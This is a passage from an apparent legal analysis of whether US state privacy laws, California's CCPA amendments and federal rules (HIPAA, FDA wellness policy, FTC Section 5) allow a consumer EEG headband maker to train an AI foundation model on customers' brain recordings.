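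The findings in HB 24-1058 favour the customer here. According to them, neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link" it to an identifiable person. Taken literally, this means that no EEG recording could count as de-identified. That goes further than the evidence supports, particularly for a short recording from four sensors. The bill also left the test for de-identification unchanged, so a court would probably apply it to the actual dataset.

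Connecticut uses nearly the same test, so this part of the analysis also applies there. The Vermont General Assembly's *House Proposal of Amendment*, the House's version of that state's 2026 law, is stricter in that the reasonable measures a company must take include the federal requirements for de-identifying medical records.

De-identifying the recordings would exempt only the training from the consent requirement. Collecting data is also processing, so if the recordings were sensitive, Interaxon needed valid consent to make them. But a company can get consent to collect recordings for sleep reports, properly de-identify them, and then train on them without asking again. This is the largest gap in the consent rule, and it exists in most states with similar laws.

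### Who can enforce it?

Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the Colorado Privacy Act. Someone in Denver who learns that Interaxon trained AI on their sleep recordings can complain to those officials but can't sue under the act.

Even a successful case might leave the model in place. HB 24-1058 added no new remedy and does not mention AI models, so an order to delete a model would have to rest on the state's general consumer protection powers. The omission was deliberate, or at least consistent with what campaigners wanted. Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, told the news site Truthout that the spirit of the Colorado, California and Montana laws was to protect neural data itself, not to regulate the AI that might use it.

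### How the other states' laws differ

The newer laws reach smaller companies than Colorado's does, and most of them require more than consent.

| State | In force | Companies covered | Requirement for using neural data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | August 2024 | 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 if the company profits from selling data | Consent, unless the identification condition applies |
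| Montana | October 2025 | Companies that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data | Consent, with separate consent for uses beyond the product's primary purpose |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Any company that handles sensitive data | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary |
| Delaware | January 2027 | 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate |
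| Vermont | January 2028 | 3,000 consumers, for sensitive data | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary |

**Montana** has the strictest wording about new uses, but its law may not apply to headband makers. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added "neurotechnology data" to the state's genetic privacy law instead of its general privacy law, as Morrison Foerster (2025) also notes. The duties fall on an "entity", which the law still defines as a company that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Interaxon, which sells a headband, does not appear to be one.

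A court might stretch the definition, because the bill's findings specifically cite unregulated consumer wearables as a problem. But it would have to do so more than once, because the rule that would best fit AI training requires separate consent for any use beyond the primary purpose of the company's "genetic testing product or service".

One Montana rule may still apply to Interaxon. A company that collects a resident's neurotechnology data in the state needs the resident's consent to transfer or store it outside the United States. The sentence containing this rule does not use the word "entity", so a regulator could argue that it covers a Canadian company that sends recordings to Canada. That argument might fail, because the sentence is in a section on the duties of an entity.

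The Montana bill's exemption for de-identified data covers only genetic data, not brain recordings. If a court did apply the law to EEG headbands, a company could not avoid it simply by removing names from the recordings, though that might work in Colorado.

**Connecticut** currently gives Muse users the most protection of these states. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 1295* (2025) classes neural data as sensitive whether or not it is used to identify someone, and it applies to any company that handles residents' sensitive data, even if it has data on only a few. WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026) confirms that the changes took effect on 1 July 2026. They came too late for the model Interaxon announced in 2025, but they cover any training on Connecticut residents' identifiable recordings after they took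 effect, including any from the unused part of Interaxon's archive.

The law also requires a company to get consent for a material new purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes nor compatible with them. To decide whether a new purpose requires consent, regulators consider what the customer reasonably expected when the company collected the data, how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how the new use might affect the customer, the company's relationship with the customer and the context of the collection, and any extra safeguards.

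For a Muse user, most of these factors favour requiring consent. People who record their sleep at home to read a report the next morning have little reason to expect that the recording will train a general-purpose model. Interaxon's best arguments would be that training has little direct effect on any one customer and that it had removed the names, since the law mentions pseudonymisation as a safeguard. Even if Interaxon passed this test, it would still need consent under the separate rule for sensitive data, which includes neural data.

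Changing a privacy policy also has the clearest consequences in Connecticut. A company that makes a retroactive material change must notify the customers it affects and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent before it uses their old data in a materially different way. If Interaxon added AI training to its policy after 1 July 2026, just posting the new version would not have been enough for its Connecticut customers. A customer can also revoke consent at any time, and the company must then stop processing the data within 15 days. The law doesn't specify how this applies to a model already trained on the data.

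Connecticut now requires privacy notices to state whether the company uses personal data to train large language models. A model trained on EEG isn't a language model, so Interaxon could truthfully say it doesn't use Muse recordings this way. It would have to disclose the training under the older, more general duty to state the purposes of processing.

**Vermont** passed two laws in 2026, but only one imposes duties on companies. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" and orders a report on possible protections by January 2027. Legislators removed the bill's enforceable privacy standards before passing it (Cooley, *From Maple to Mind Taps*, 2026). The state's new general privacy law, S.71, requires consent starting in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until mid-2029 companies will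 have 60 days to correct any violation the attorney general considers curable.

S.71 allows a company to use neural data only if the customer has consented and the use is reasonably necessary for the purposes for which the company collected the data. The law firm Cooley sees a credible argument that a company may train its own model to improve the same focus-training product that supplied the data, but it thinks training a third party's model would fail the test. A general-purpose model made by the headband company Interaxon falls between these examples, and whether the training was allowed would depend largely on what Interaxon used the model for.

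A company could try to meet the necessity requirement by listing AI training as one of its purposes from the start. Cooley treats this as an open question. If it works, the requirement adds little, because training is always necessary for the purpose of training. Connecticut's law is more vulnerable to this tactic than Vermont's because it compares the use with the purposes for which the company *processes* sensitive data, while Vermont's compares it with the purposes for which the company *collected* the data. Both states would still require informed consent, so customers would at least know about the training.

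Delaware's governor signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* notes that many of its changes resemble Connecticut's. Its limits on selling sensitive data are tighter. A company may sell such data only if disclosing it is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer asked for, and must keep a record of the customer's consent for five years. This would restrict the sale of brain recordings much more than a company's use of them to train its own model.

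Some states also regulate consumer health data separately, including Washington (under its My Health My Data Act), Nevada and Connecticut, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Whether these laws protect a Muse user depends on how they define health data. Connecticut's definition covers personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. A recording would have a good chance of meeting that definition if Interaxon used it to look for signs of cognitive decline, but not if the company used it to time a meditation session.

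### Which signals count as neural data?

All of these laws that define neural data cover EEG, because it measures brain activity. They differ on other signals, and Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, observes that the first four states each chose a different definition. Colorado, Montana and California include both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body), while Connecticut and Vermont include only the central nervous system. A wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would therefore produce neural data under Colorado's law but not under Connecticut's.

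This makes no difference to a Muse's EEG channels, but the newest model also records fNIRS, which uses light to measure oxygen in the brain. None of the definitions in Colorado, Connecticut, Montana or Vermont requires an electrical signal, so a company can't exclude fNIRS just because it is optical. The company could argue that fNIRS measures blood and not the nervous system. That argument seems weak in Colorado and Connecticut, because fNIRS measures blood to find out what the brain is doing.

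The argument that fNIRS data isn't covered is stronger in Montana, which excludes information about the "downstream physical effects of neural activity" and gives pupil dilation and breathing rate as examples. The extra blood flow to active parts of the brain, which fNIRS detects, is arguably a similar effect. However, Montana's definition also includes data "associated with neural activity", which describes fNIRS data well.

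### Should the laws protect more than neural data?

Magee and colleagues think that lawmakers have defined the protected category too narrowly. Brain recordings deserve protection because companies can use them to infer what people think, feel or want, but companies can make similar inferences from other sensors. Eye tracking can show what catches someone's attention, and heart rate can show emotional arousal. A law limited to neural data may require consent for a headband's EEG but not for the pulse reading from a watch worn on the same night, even if a company feeds both into one model to estimate the wearer's mood.

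They propose protecting "cognitive biometric data" instead, which would include neural data and any data from other body sensors that a company could process to infer mental states. They point out that Colorado's own findings support the wider category. The legislators justified protecting neural data because it can reveal health, emotions and mental states, but they protected other bodily data only when a company uses it for identification.

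The main argument for a narrow category is that companies and regulators can tell what falls inside it. A manufacturer knows whether its device measures the nervous system, but it may not know whether someone could infer a mental state from the device's data, and the answer can change as models improve. Magee and colleagues note that more than one in five Americans regularly use fitness wearables, so the wider category would bring a very large market under the consent rule. But they argue that biometric laws have remained workable despite similar uncertainty, and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful cases.

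Supporters of a narrow category can also argue that brain data is fundamentally different from other data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste maintain that mental privacy raises problems beyond those of traditional data protection. Colorado's legislators stressed that people disclose neural data involuntarily and can't know what a company will decode from it later. Involuntary disclosure doesn't distinguish EEG from heart rate, since few people can control their pulse either. Future decoding is a better reason to treat EEG differently, because a pulse can probably reveal only a limited amount however good the software becomes, while nobody knows how much a company will eventually extract from a brain recording.

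Narrowing a bill may also do more for privacy if the broader version would fail. Colorado's legislators began with a broad definition of biological data and narrowed it after lobbying, but they passed protection for neural data almost unanimously. The larger dispute is about what to regulate. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) lists the data, the technology, its developers, its users and the resulting harms as possible targets, and finds no settled answer. Farahany could influence the answer because she chairs a Uniform Law Commission committee on mental privacy. The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* describes the committee as preparing a proposal for how states should regulate the subject.

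Scientific American reports a related objection from Ienca and Farahany, who fear that the laws protect raw recordings but not the conclusions companies draw by combining them with other data. Newer laws partly address this. Connecticut now gives consumers access to inferences a company has derived from their personal data. In Delaware, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, an inference will count as sensitive when someone uses it to reveal or identify a sensitive category. An inference about a person's mental health could therefore need consent even if it came from a watch's data.

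A wider category would not have changed the outcome for the EEG that Interaxon used, because that was already neural data. Magee and colleagues' proposal to continue heightened protection after a company de-identifies or aggregates the data would have mattered more, because companies could no longer remove identities and then train on the data without asking. It would also make some research harder. A study like the one by Banville and colleagues might need consent from each of the thousands of Muse users whose de-identified recordings it used.

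## California

California was the second state to protect neural data by name, and its rule is weaker than Colorado's. A company in California can use brain recordings without asking permission, but it must tell customers what it will use the recordings for, and customers can order it to stop some of those uses.

The difference may matter less to Muse owners than it seems, because Interaxon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, and even the weaker rule requires notice. A Muse owner in Los Angeles would have a fairly good complaint if Interaxon is big enough for the law to apply and the recordings were still personal information after the company removed names and email addresses.

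### What SB 1223 added

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) dates from 2018 and covers almost every kind of personal information. Voters amended it in 2020 through Proposition 24, which created a category called sensitive personal information. The California Legislature's bill analysis *SB 923 (Becker)* explains that the measure also set up a privacy agency to write regulations and enforce the act.

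SB 1223 added neural data to the sensitive category. The governor approved it on 28 September 2024, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024). It took effect on 1 January 2025, and Interaxon announced its brain foundation model that March. Staff of the state's privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, had recommended supporting the bill because it would increase protection for this data (CPPA, 2024).

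Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) gives California's definition of neural data: information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" that is "not inferred from nonneural information". EEG from a Muse headband easily meets the first part.

The second part excludes inferences about the brain from other sensors. A watch that estimates sleep stages from pulse and movement doesn't produce neural data, even if its estimate matches the one a headband makes from EEG. Magee and colleagues object to this kind of distinction. But the exclusion covers only inferences from *non-neural* information, which suggests that a sleep stage inferred from EEG is still neural data.

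The exclusion also makes the status of fNIRS, the optical measurement in the newest Muse, less certain than in Colorado. Interaxon could argue that fNIRS measures blood oxygen, which is non-neural information, and that software infers brain activity from it. A regulator could reply that EEG is also indirect because it measures voltages on the scalp.

Neural data wasn't a category in the act before 2025, but its other parts already applied to training. Information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health already counted as sensitive, and a sleep report arguably concerns health. More importantly, the rules on notice, purpose and deletion cover all personal information, so a complaint that a business broke them doesn't depend on SB 1223.

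### Whether Interaxon is big enough

The act protects California residents wherever the company has its headquarters, but it applies only to a for-profit business that does business in the state and meets at least one of three conditions:

- Its gross revenue in the previous year was above a threshold of $25 million, which the state raised to $26.625 million in 2025 to account for inflation.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year.
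- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The revenue test is the most likely to cover Interaxon. It counts worldwide revenue, including sales in Toronto and London. If headbands sold for $400 each, a company would exceed the threshold by selling about 67,000 a year, or fewer if it also charged for subscriptions. Interaxon is privately held and doesn't have to publish its revenue.

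To reach the 100,000 threshold in California, a company has to buy, sell or share people's data, whereas in Colorado handling the data is enough. The California act defines sharing as disclosing information so that another company can target advertising based on someone's activity across different websites. Interaxon could reach the threshold if advertising trackers on its website passed on data about enough Californian visitors. Training a model in-house on customers' recordings wouldn't count towards the total.

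A headband start-up could easily fall below all three CCPA thresholds. Its California customers would then have no rights under the act, however sensitive their recordings were. Connecticut's law, by contrast, covers any company that handles residents' sensitive data.

### Notice and purpose

A business must tell customers which categories of information it collects, and for what purposes, at or before the time of collection. This notice can link to the privacy policy. If neither Interaxon's app nor its policy mentioned AI training, the notice was incomplete.

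Interaxon might answer that it had disclosed the purpose in general terms. Many companies reserve the right in their privacy policies to use data to "improve our products", and can describe model training that way. The strength of this defence depends on the wording of the old policy and how much detail a regulator expects.

The act's purpose limitation rule has two parts. GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026) reproduces both in the text of a bill to amend them. One part bars a business from using data for a new, incompatible purpose without first giving notice. Alone, it would let a company use data for almost anything once it had updated its notice. The other part, which a new notice doesn't automatically satisfy, requires the use to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the original purposes, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which the business collected the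 data.

The agency's regulations make the second part stricter. The purposes must be consistent with what the consumer reasonably expects, which depends on factors such as the type of data, the consumer's relationship with the business, and how clearly the business disclosed the purpose. A business must get consent for any use that fails this test, so an unexpected use of a brain recording can require consent even though California has no general consent rule for neural data.

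Even industry groups treat this regulation as a serious limit. The Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter from a trade association of advertising technology companies, lists it among the act's existing protections for sensitive data. The association says the act would prohibit selling health data to law enforcement, for example, if consumers didn't reasonably expect it. By the same reasoning, the act could prohibit training a general-purpose AI model on sleep recordings.

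As in Colorado, Interaxon could more easily defend training a model to improve the sleep report than training one to group people by signs of cognitive decline. For the first use, a regulator might accept a general statement about improving the product, but I think the second needed either a clear disclosure at the start or consent later.

The same test applies to the unused part of Interaxon's archive. The company's revised policy gives notice to people who start using a Muse now. To train on the recordings of someone in Los Angeles who recorded their sleep in 2022, Interaxon would have to show that training was compatible with the context of the recording, or ask for their consent.

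### The right to limit

The CCPA also gives customers the right to limit how a business uses their sensitive information. A customer can direct the business to use it only as needed to provide the services an average customer would reasonably expect, and for a few other purposes listed in the law. The business may use the data more widely until the customer objects, and then needs the customer's consent to resume.

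A business that uses sensitive data for anything beyond the permitted purposes must tell customers that it does so and that they can object. Without that notice, the right to object is of little practical use, since a Muse owner who doesn't know about the training has no particular reason to object to it. The right also applies only from the date of the request, so objecting doesn't undo training that has already finished.

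One of the listed purposes could allow Interaxon to keep using a customer's recordings after the customer has exercised the right to limit. It covers work to verify or maintain the quality or safety of the company's own service or device, and to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" it. Training a model so that the Muse detects deep sleep more accurately may fall under this purpose.

But that permission probably doesn't extend to every model a headband company might build. The act's definition of business purposes also includes "internal research for technological development", but the right to limit doesn't include such research in its list of uses that customers can't refuse. The drafters of Proposition 24, which created the right to limit, evidently distinguished research on new technology from improving an existing product, and let customers refuse the research. A foundation model that Interaxon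 built to license to drug companies would count as research. A model that served both the headband and outside clients would be harder to classify.

### Data not used to infer characteristics

Another exception could put AI training outside the right to limit altogether. The right doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The exception makes most sense for incidental uses. For example, a shop that photocopies a passport to check a customer's age also learns the customer's nationality, but isn't trying to profile the customer.

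Interaxon could argue that training fits the exception because nobody is trying to learn anything about the person recorded. In the first stage of training, the model only predicts hidden pieces of Alice's recording. It doesn't produce a statement that she sleeps badly or is losing her memory, and the company may never look at her recording again once training ends. The exception refers to characteristics of "a consumer", which most naturally means an identifiable individual.

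The argument against applying the exception is based on the word "purpose". Companies build brain foundation models to infer things about people, such as sleep stage, level of attention or neurological health, and predicting hidden pieces of signal is a step towards that. The statute says "a consumer", not "the consumer", so inferring a future customer's characteristics may be enough to rule out the exception. Alice may also be one of those future customers, if the finished model produces her next sleep report.

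Interaxon's argument is also weaker for later stages of training. To adapt the model to predict age, developers have it estimate Alice's age from her recording and then correct it using her actual age. The software thus infers one of Alice's characteristics, although only to improve its later estimates. Banville and colleagues trained models to predict Muse users' ages in this way.

Another dispute is whether the exception applies to the data or to each use of it. Interaxon collects EEG to report on the wearer's sleep or meditation, which plainly involves inferring characteristics, so its recordings could never qualify if the exception applied to the data. But the phrase "collected *or* processed" suggests that a later use can qualify on its own. The agency's regulations list the exception alongside other permitted uses, which supports the same reading.

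The exception probably doesn't cover training a model that a company advertises as able to detect things about people. If it did, a business could avoid the right to limit by splitting any profiling project into two steps, learning the patterns from one group of customers and applying them to the next. The argument for the exception is stronger for the first stage of training on recordings without names, and a court that focused on each individual consumer could accept it.

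Whether the exception applies is a difficult question, but if it does, the customer would lose only the right to object. Data that falls under the exception is still personal information, so Interaxon would still have to give notice, respect the purpose limitation rule and handle deletion requests.

### When a recording stops being personal information

None of these rules applies to de-identified data. California uses essentially the same test as Colorado, so removing names and email addresses isn't enough by itself, and Interaxon would again need to have made the public commitment before it trained the model.

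California's definition of personal information is slightly wider in that it includes information someone could reasonably link to a particular household, as noted in CalChamber's *AB 1542 (Ward) Sensitive Personal Information* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and other business groups. A recording that includes a home's IP address could qualify even if two people there share the headband and nobody can tell which of them wore it.

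The same business groups see a possible drafting error in the act. The definition of personal information excludes de-identified data, but the separate definition of *sensitive* personal information excludes only publicly available information, so one could argue that a brain recording stays sensitive after de-identification. This argument is weak for neural data because the category SB 1223 created, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, is "personal information that reveals neural data". A recording therefore has to be personal information before it can be sensitive. The groups raised the point while opposing a bill, when it helped them to describe the existing law as uncertain.

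### Personal information inside a trained model

California passed a second amendment to the act in 2024, AB 1008, which McDermott Will & Emery's *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions* discusses alongside SB 1223. AB 1008 clarified that personal information can exist in many formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A company therefore can't assume that the act stops applying to someone's data once the data is inside a model.

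The clause is fairly easy to apply to a chatbot, which contains personal information if it can repeat a customer's home address from its training data. A brain foundation model usually produces predictions or embeddings, and Tai's audit of such models didn't recover any raw brainwaves. Even if someone extracted a stretch of signal from Interaxon's model, the signal would be personal information only if they could reasonably link it to a particular person or household.

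The clause more plausibly concerns personal information that a model retained from training. Under that reading, the evidence so far doesn't show that an EEG model such as Interaxon's is covered. Read literally, the clause would cover Interaxon's model because it outputs personal information every time it reports on a named customer's sleep. But a simple formula that estimates fitness from someone's pulse would then also "contain" personal information.

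If a model trained on EEG recordings were covered, a customer's right to delete could extend to the model as well as the stored recordings. The amendment doesn't specify how a company should comply. The company might have to retrain the model, or blocking certain outputs might be enough. Blocking outputs works for a chatbot that repeats addresses, but it makes little sense for a model whose parameters have all shifted slightly because of one person's sleep recordings.

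The right to delete stored recordings is more straightforward. Even the original version of the right covers a Muse recording, because it comes directly from the customer. The business can refuse in some circumstances, including when it needs the data for internal uses that match the customer's expectations and the context in which they provided it. Interaxon could cite this exception to keep recordings for training, but it would again face the difficulty that customers didn't expect a use nobody had told them about.

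### Who can act on a complaint

CalPrivacy and the state attorney general enforce the act. The agency can order a business to stop a violation and impose a fine, while the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty and an injunction. In 2025, the maximum fine or civil penalty rose with inflation from $2,500 to $2,663 per violation, and from $7,500 to $7,988 per intentional violation. If Interaxon trained on recordings from 1,000 Californians and a court counted each person as one unintentional violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2.7 million.

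The agency has five years from a violation to begin a case, so it can still investigate training from early 2025. Neither the agency nor the attorney general has express power to order a company to destroy a model. The attorney general could ask a court to require this in an injunction, arguing that the company would otherwise keep benefiting from the violation.

A Muse owner in California can complain to state regulators but can't sue under the CCPA over AI training, because the act allows private lawsuits only after certain data breaches. The owner might instead be able to sue under the state constitution, whose right to privacy applies to private companies as well as the government. They would have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. Secretly using someone's brain recordings seems serious, but the company would respond that it removed the names and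 that nobody learned anything about the person.

### The bills of 2026

In 2026 California's legislature passed three bills relevant to neural data, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them. None of the three would have stopped Interaxon from training its own model on customers' recordings.

| Bill | Outcome | Main change | Effect for a Muse owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 1883 | Became law on 30 September 2026 | Bans employers from collecting neural data with AI surveillance tools | None, unless an employer supplies the headband |
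| SB 923 | Signed | Extends the right to delete to data from third parties | Helps if another company obtains the recordings |
| AB 1542 | Vetoed on 27 September 2026 | Would have banned selling or sharing sensitive data | Would have blocked sales, but not training by Interaxon |

New California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify another date, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

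**AB 1883** is the only one of the three that mentions neural data. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) gives the final text, which bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool to collect employees' neural data or to recognise their emotions. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The bill exempts some aviation, defence and space work where an employer needs the tool to comply with federal requirements.

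The case for the law is that employees can't freely refuse. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version, argues that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for a job. That version would have regulated workplace surveillance much more broadly, but legislators cut it back. The bill's author also removed employees' right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill as part of a coalition.

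It is not entirely clear from the final wording whether the ban covers safety equipment. Under one sentence, the ban "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety". A trucking company could cite this to justify giving drivers an EEG headband that detects drowsiness. But the rest of the sentence refers to tools that the ban doesn't cover anyway, so a court might decide that it creates no exemption for brain recordings.

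**SB 923** changes who has to honour a deletion request. The existing right covers information a business collected *from* a consumer, and the new law covers information it collected *about* them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CalPrivacy sponsored the bill to close this gap, as its *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) explains. *California Legislation* (2026), a session review by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, confirms that Newsom signed it.

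Muse owners could already ask Interaxon to delete their recordings. If Interaxon passed identifiable recordings to an AI developer, the new right would let owners ask the developer to delete them too, provided the developer met the CCPA's thresholds and the owners knew it had the data. A business that operates only online must also offer a web form or similar tool for privacy requests, where an email address used to be enough.

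**AB 1542** caused the largest dispute. It would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information, including neural data, to third parties or sharing it with them. Supporters argued that existing law wrongly puts the burden on consumers. According to an official analysis, California Legislature's *AB 1542*, consumers have to opt out of the sale of their sensitive information, just as they do for any other personal information. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, said that these sales can lead to stalking, identity theft and price discrimination, and that companies shouldn't sell people's data without their knowledge.

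Business groups objected mainly that the ban would apply even when the customer wanted the company to share the data. CalChamber gave the example of a car that sends its location to another company after a crash. It also warned that the bill would weaken fraud checks that combine signals from many merchants, and that the bill had no exception for academic research. The Network Advertising Initiative said a ban would favour the largest technology companies, which hold enough data of their own to target advertising without buying more.

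Some of these objections applied more strongly to the bill as introduced than to the version that reached the governor. The final text kept an existing rule that a disclosure isn't a sale if the consumer directs the business to make it, so a Muse owner could still have told Interaxon to send recordings to a doctor or a research project. But it was unclear how far that rule would protect a company whose customer had only ticked a consent box, so the advertisers' concern was reasonable.

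Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered a "categorical ban" on these practices "a step too far". In *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*, Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports called the veto a gift to data brokers and scammers. The organisation noted that several other states, including Connecticut and Maryland, had already banned or heavily restricted sales of some sensitive data.

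The bill would have stopped a headband maker from selling identifiable brain recordings to an AI company, and few of these businesses have promised not to do that. It would not have stopped a buyer from acquiring the whole company along with its archive, because the CCPA doesn't treat that as a sale of the data. The advertisers' point about large technology companies also applies to Interaxon, because a business that trains its own model on data it already has doesn't need to sell or share anything.

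The Network Advertising Initiative proposed an alternative that would have done more for Muse owners than the bill it opposed. It asked for a new bill requiring businesses to get informed, opt-in consent before processing sensitive information at all. Interaxon would then have needed consent before training on identifiable recordings. CalChamber also suggested opt-in consent, but only for selling and sharing, and said it was still considering whether that would resolve its concerns. Both groups made these proposals while trying to defeat a stricter bill, so they might not support a consent requirement if legislators introduced one.

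## United States federal law

In states without a general privacy law, Muse owners depend mainly on federal law. Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and as of October 2025 there was no federal law on neural data either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). Federal rules on health privacy and medical devices mostly don't apply to a headband that people buy for themselves, so protecting these owners falls mostly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

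The FTC could make a reasonable case against Interaxon if the company's old privacy policy misled customers about how their recordings were used. But the agency couldn't fine the company for a first violation, and it has recently been reluctant to make companies destroy AI models.

### Why health privacy law doesn't reach the headband

The main federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. Interaxon does not belong to any of these groups when it sells a headband directly to a customer.

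HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the data and why, although ZME Science describes the gap as one between medical devices, which must comply, and wellness products, which need not. If a sleep clinic lent a patient a Muse and hired Interaxon to process the recordings, HIPAA would cover them. If a Muse owner emails a sleep report to her doctor, HIPAA covers the doctor's copy but not the original on Interaxon's servers.

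Even if HIPAA had applied, it might not have prevented the training. A hospital can use patient data freely after de-identifying it, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing names and email addresses wouldn't be enough for the first method, because the list also includes account numbers, device serial numbers and exact dates. It also includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, so a regulator could argue that an EEG recording is itself an identifier.

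### Why a wellness headband avoids most medical device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that their makers intend for diagnosing or treating disease. Its current policy on wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on 6 January 2026. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses little safety risk.

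The Muse fits this policy fairly well. Sleep management, relaxation and mental acuity are all on the FDA's list of wellness uses, and the headband doesn't pierce the skin. One of the agency's examples is a wristband that reports sleep quality, pulse and blood pressure. But none of the examples uses EEG, and the FDA advises companies to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. It regulates hospital EEG machines, so the headband's status depends heavily on what Interaxon claims it can do.

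The app is more securely exempt from FDA medical device rules than the headband. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress excluded wellness software from the definition of a medical device, while wellness hardware avoids the device rules only because the FDA chooses not to enforce them. The agency could therefore start enforcing them against headbands without a new law.

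Interaxon would lose this exemption for a product it marketed as a screening tool for cognitive decline, a use close to one it has advertised for its foundation model. It might keep the exemption for a less specific feature. A wellness product can suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the usual range, provided it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A brain foundation model could therefore be used for health-related purposes in a product that the FDA never reviews.

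Stricter device rules wouldn't have resolved the complaint about Muse recordings. The FDA reviews whether a device is safe and works, and a company can prove both without asking customers whether it may train AI on their data.

### Whether silence about AI training is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It applies to companies regardless of how many customers they have, and it covers foreign companies whose conduct foreseeably injures people in the United States. It can also cover neural data without defining the term. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can use Section 5 against the collection, use or sharing of brain recordings, but only case by case.

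Deception and unfairness are separate tests. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC considers a practice deceptive if:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

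The FTC usually accuses a company of breaking a promise, but Interaxon's policy didn't mention AI training at all, which is the main difficulty in its case. In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an outside company, Clarifai, access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data. Clarifai used the photos to train facial-recognition models. According to the FTC, OkCupid's policy promised not to share personal information except in ways it listed, and sharing with Clarifai wasn't one of them. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case as fitting "squarely within traditional deception doctrine". Interaxon trained its own model, so a promise about sharing wouldn't decide its case.

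Leaving something out can still be deceptive if it makes the company's other statements misleading. If Interaxon's old policy listed the ways it used recordings and left out AI training, a customer would reasonably have taken the list as complete. A policy that said almost nothing about use would be harder to challenge as deceptive. In a 1984 decision about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC held that saying nothing about a danger was not deceptive, but it found the company's conduct unfair. Press accounts don't quote Interaxon's old policy, so it isn't clear which case applies.

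The reasonable-consumer test, like Connecticut's test of reasonable expectations, favours customers, because few Muse owners would have expected their sleep recordings to train a general-purpose model. Interaxon's 2025 press releases don't change that. FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that the key concept in judging AI deepfakes was "a reasonable user's expectation", and that details such as a misrepresentation or material omission would matter in future cases (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

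Whether the omission was material depends on customers' behaviour, which the FTC could test by surveying Muse owners. Emotiv's new opt-in terms could also provide evidence. If many Emotiv customers refuse permission, a headband maker would find it difficult to argue that training makes no difference to customers.

Removing names matters less under Section 5 than under state law, because Section 5 has no exemption for de-identified data. In a 2012 report, the FTC set out a test for de-identification much like the one Colorado later adopted. If Interaxon can still easily connect the training recordings to accounts, the word "de-identified" in its revised policy could itself be deceptive.

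### Whether undisclosed training is unfair

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company made a misleading statement.

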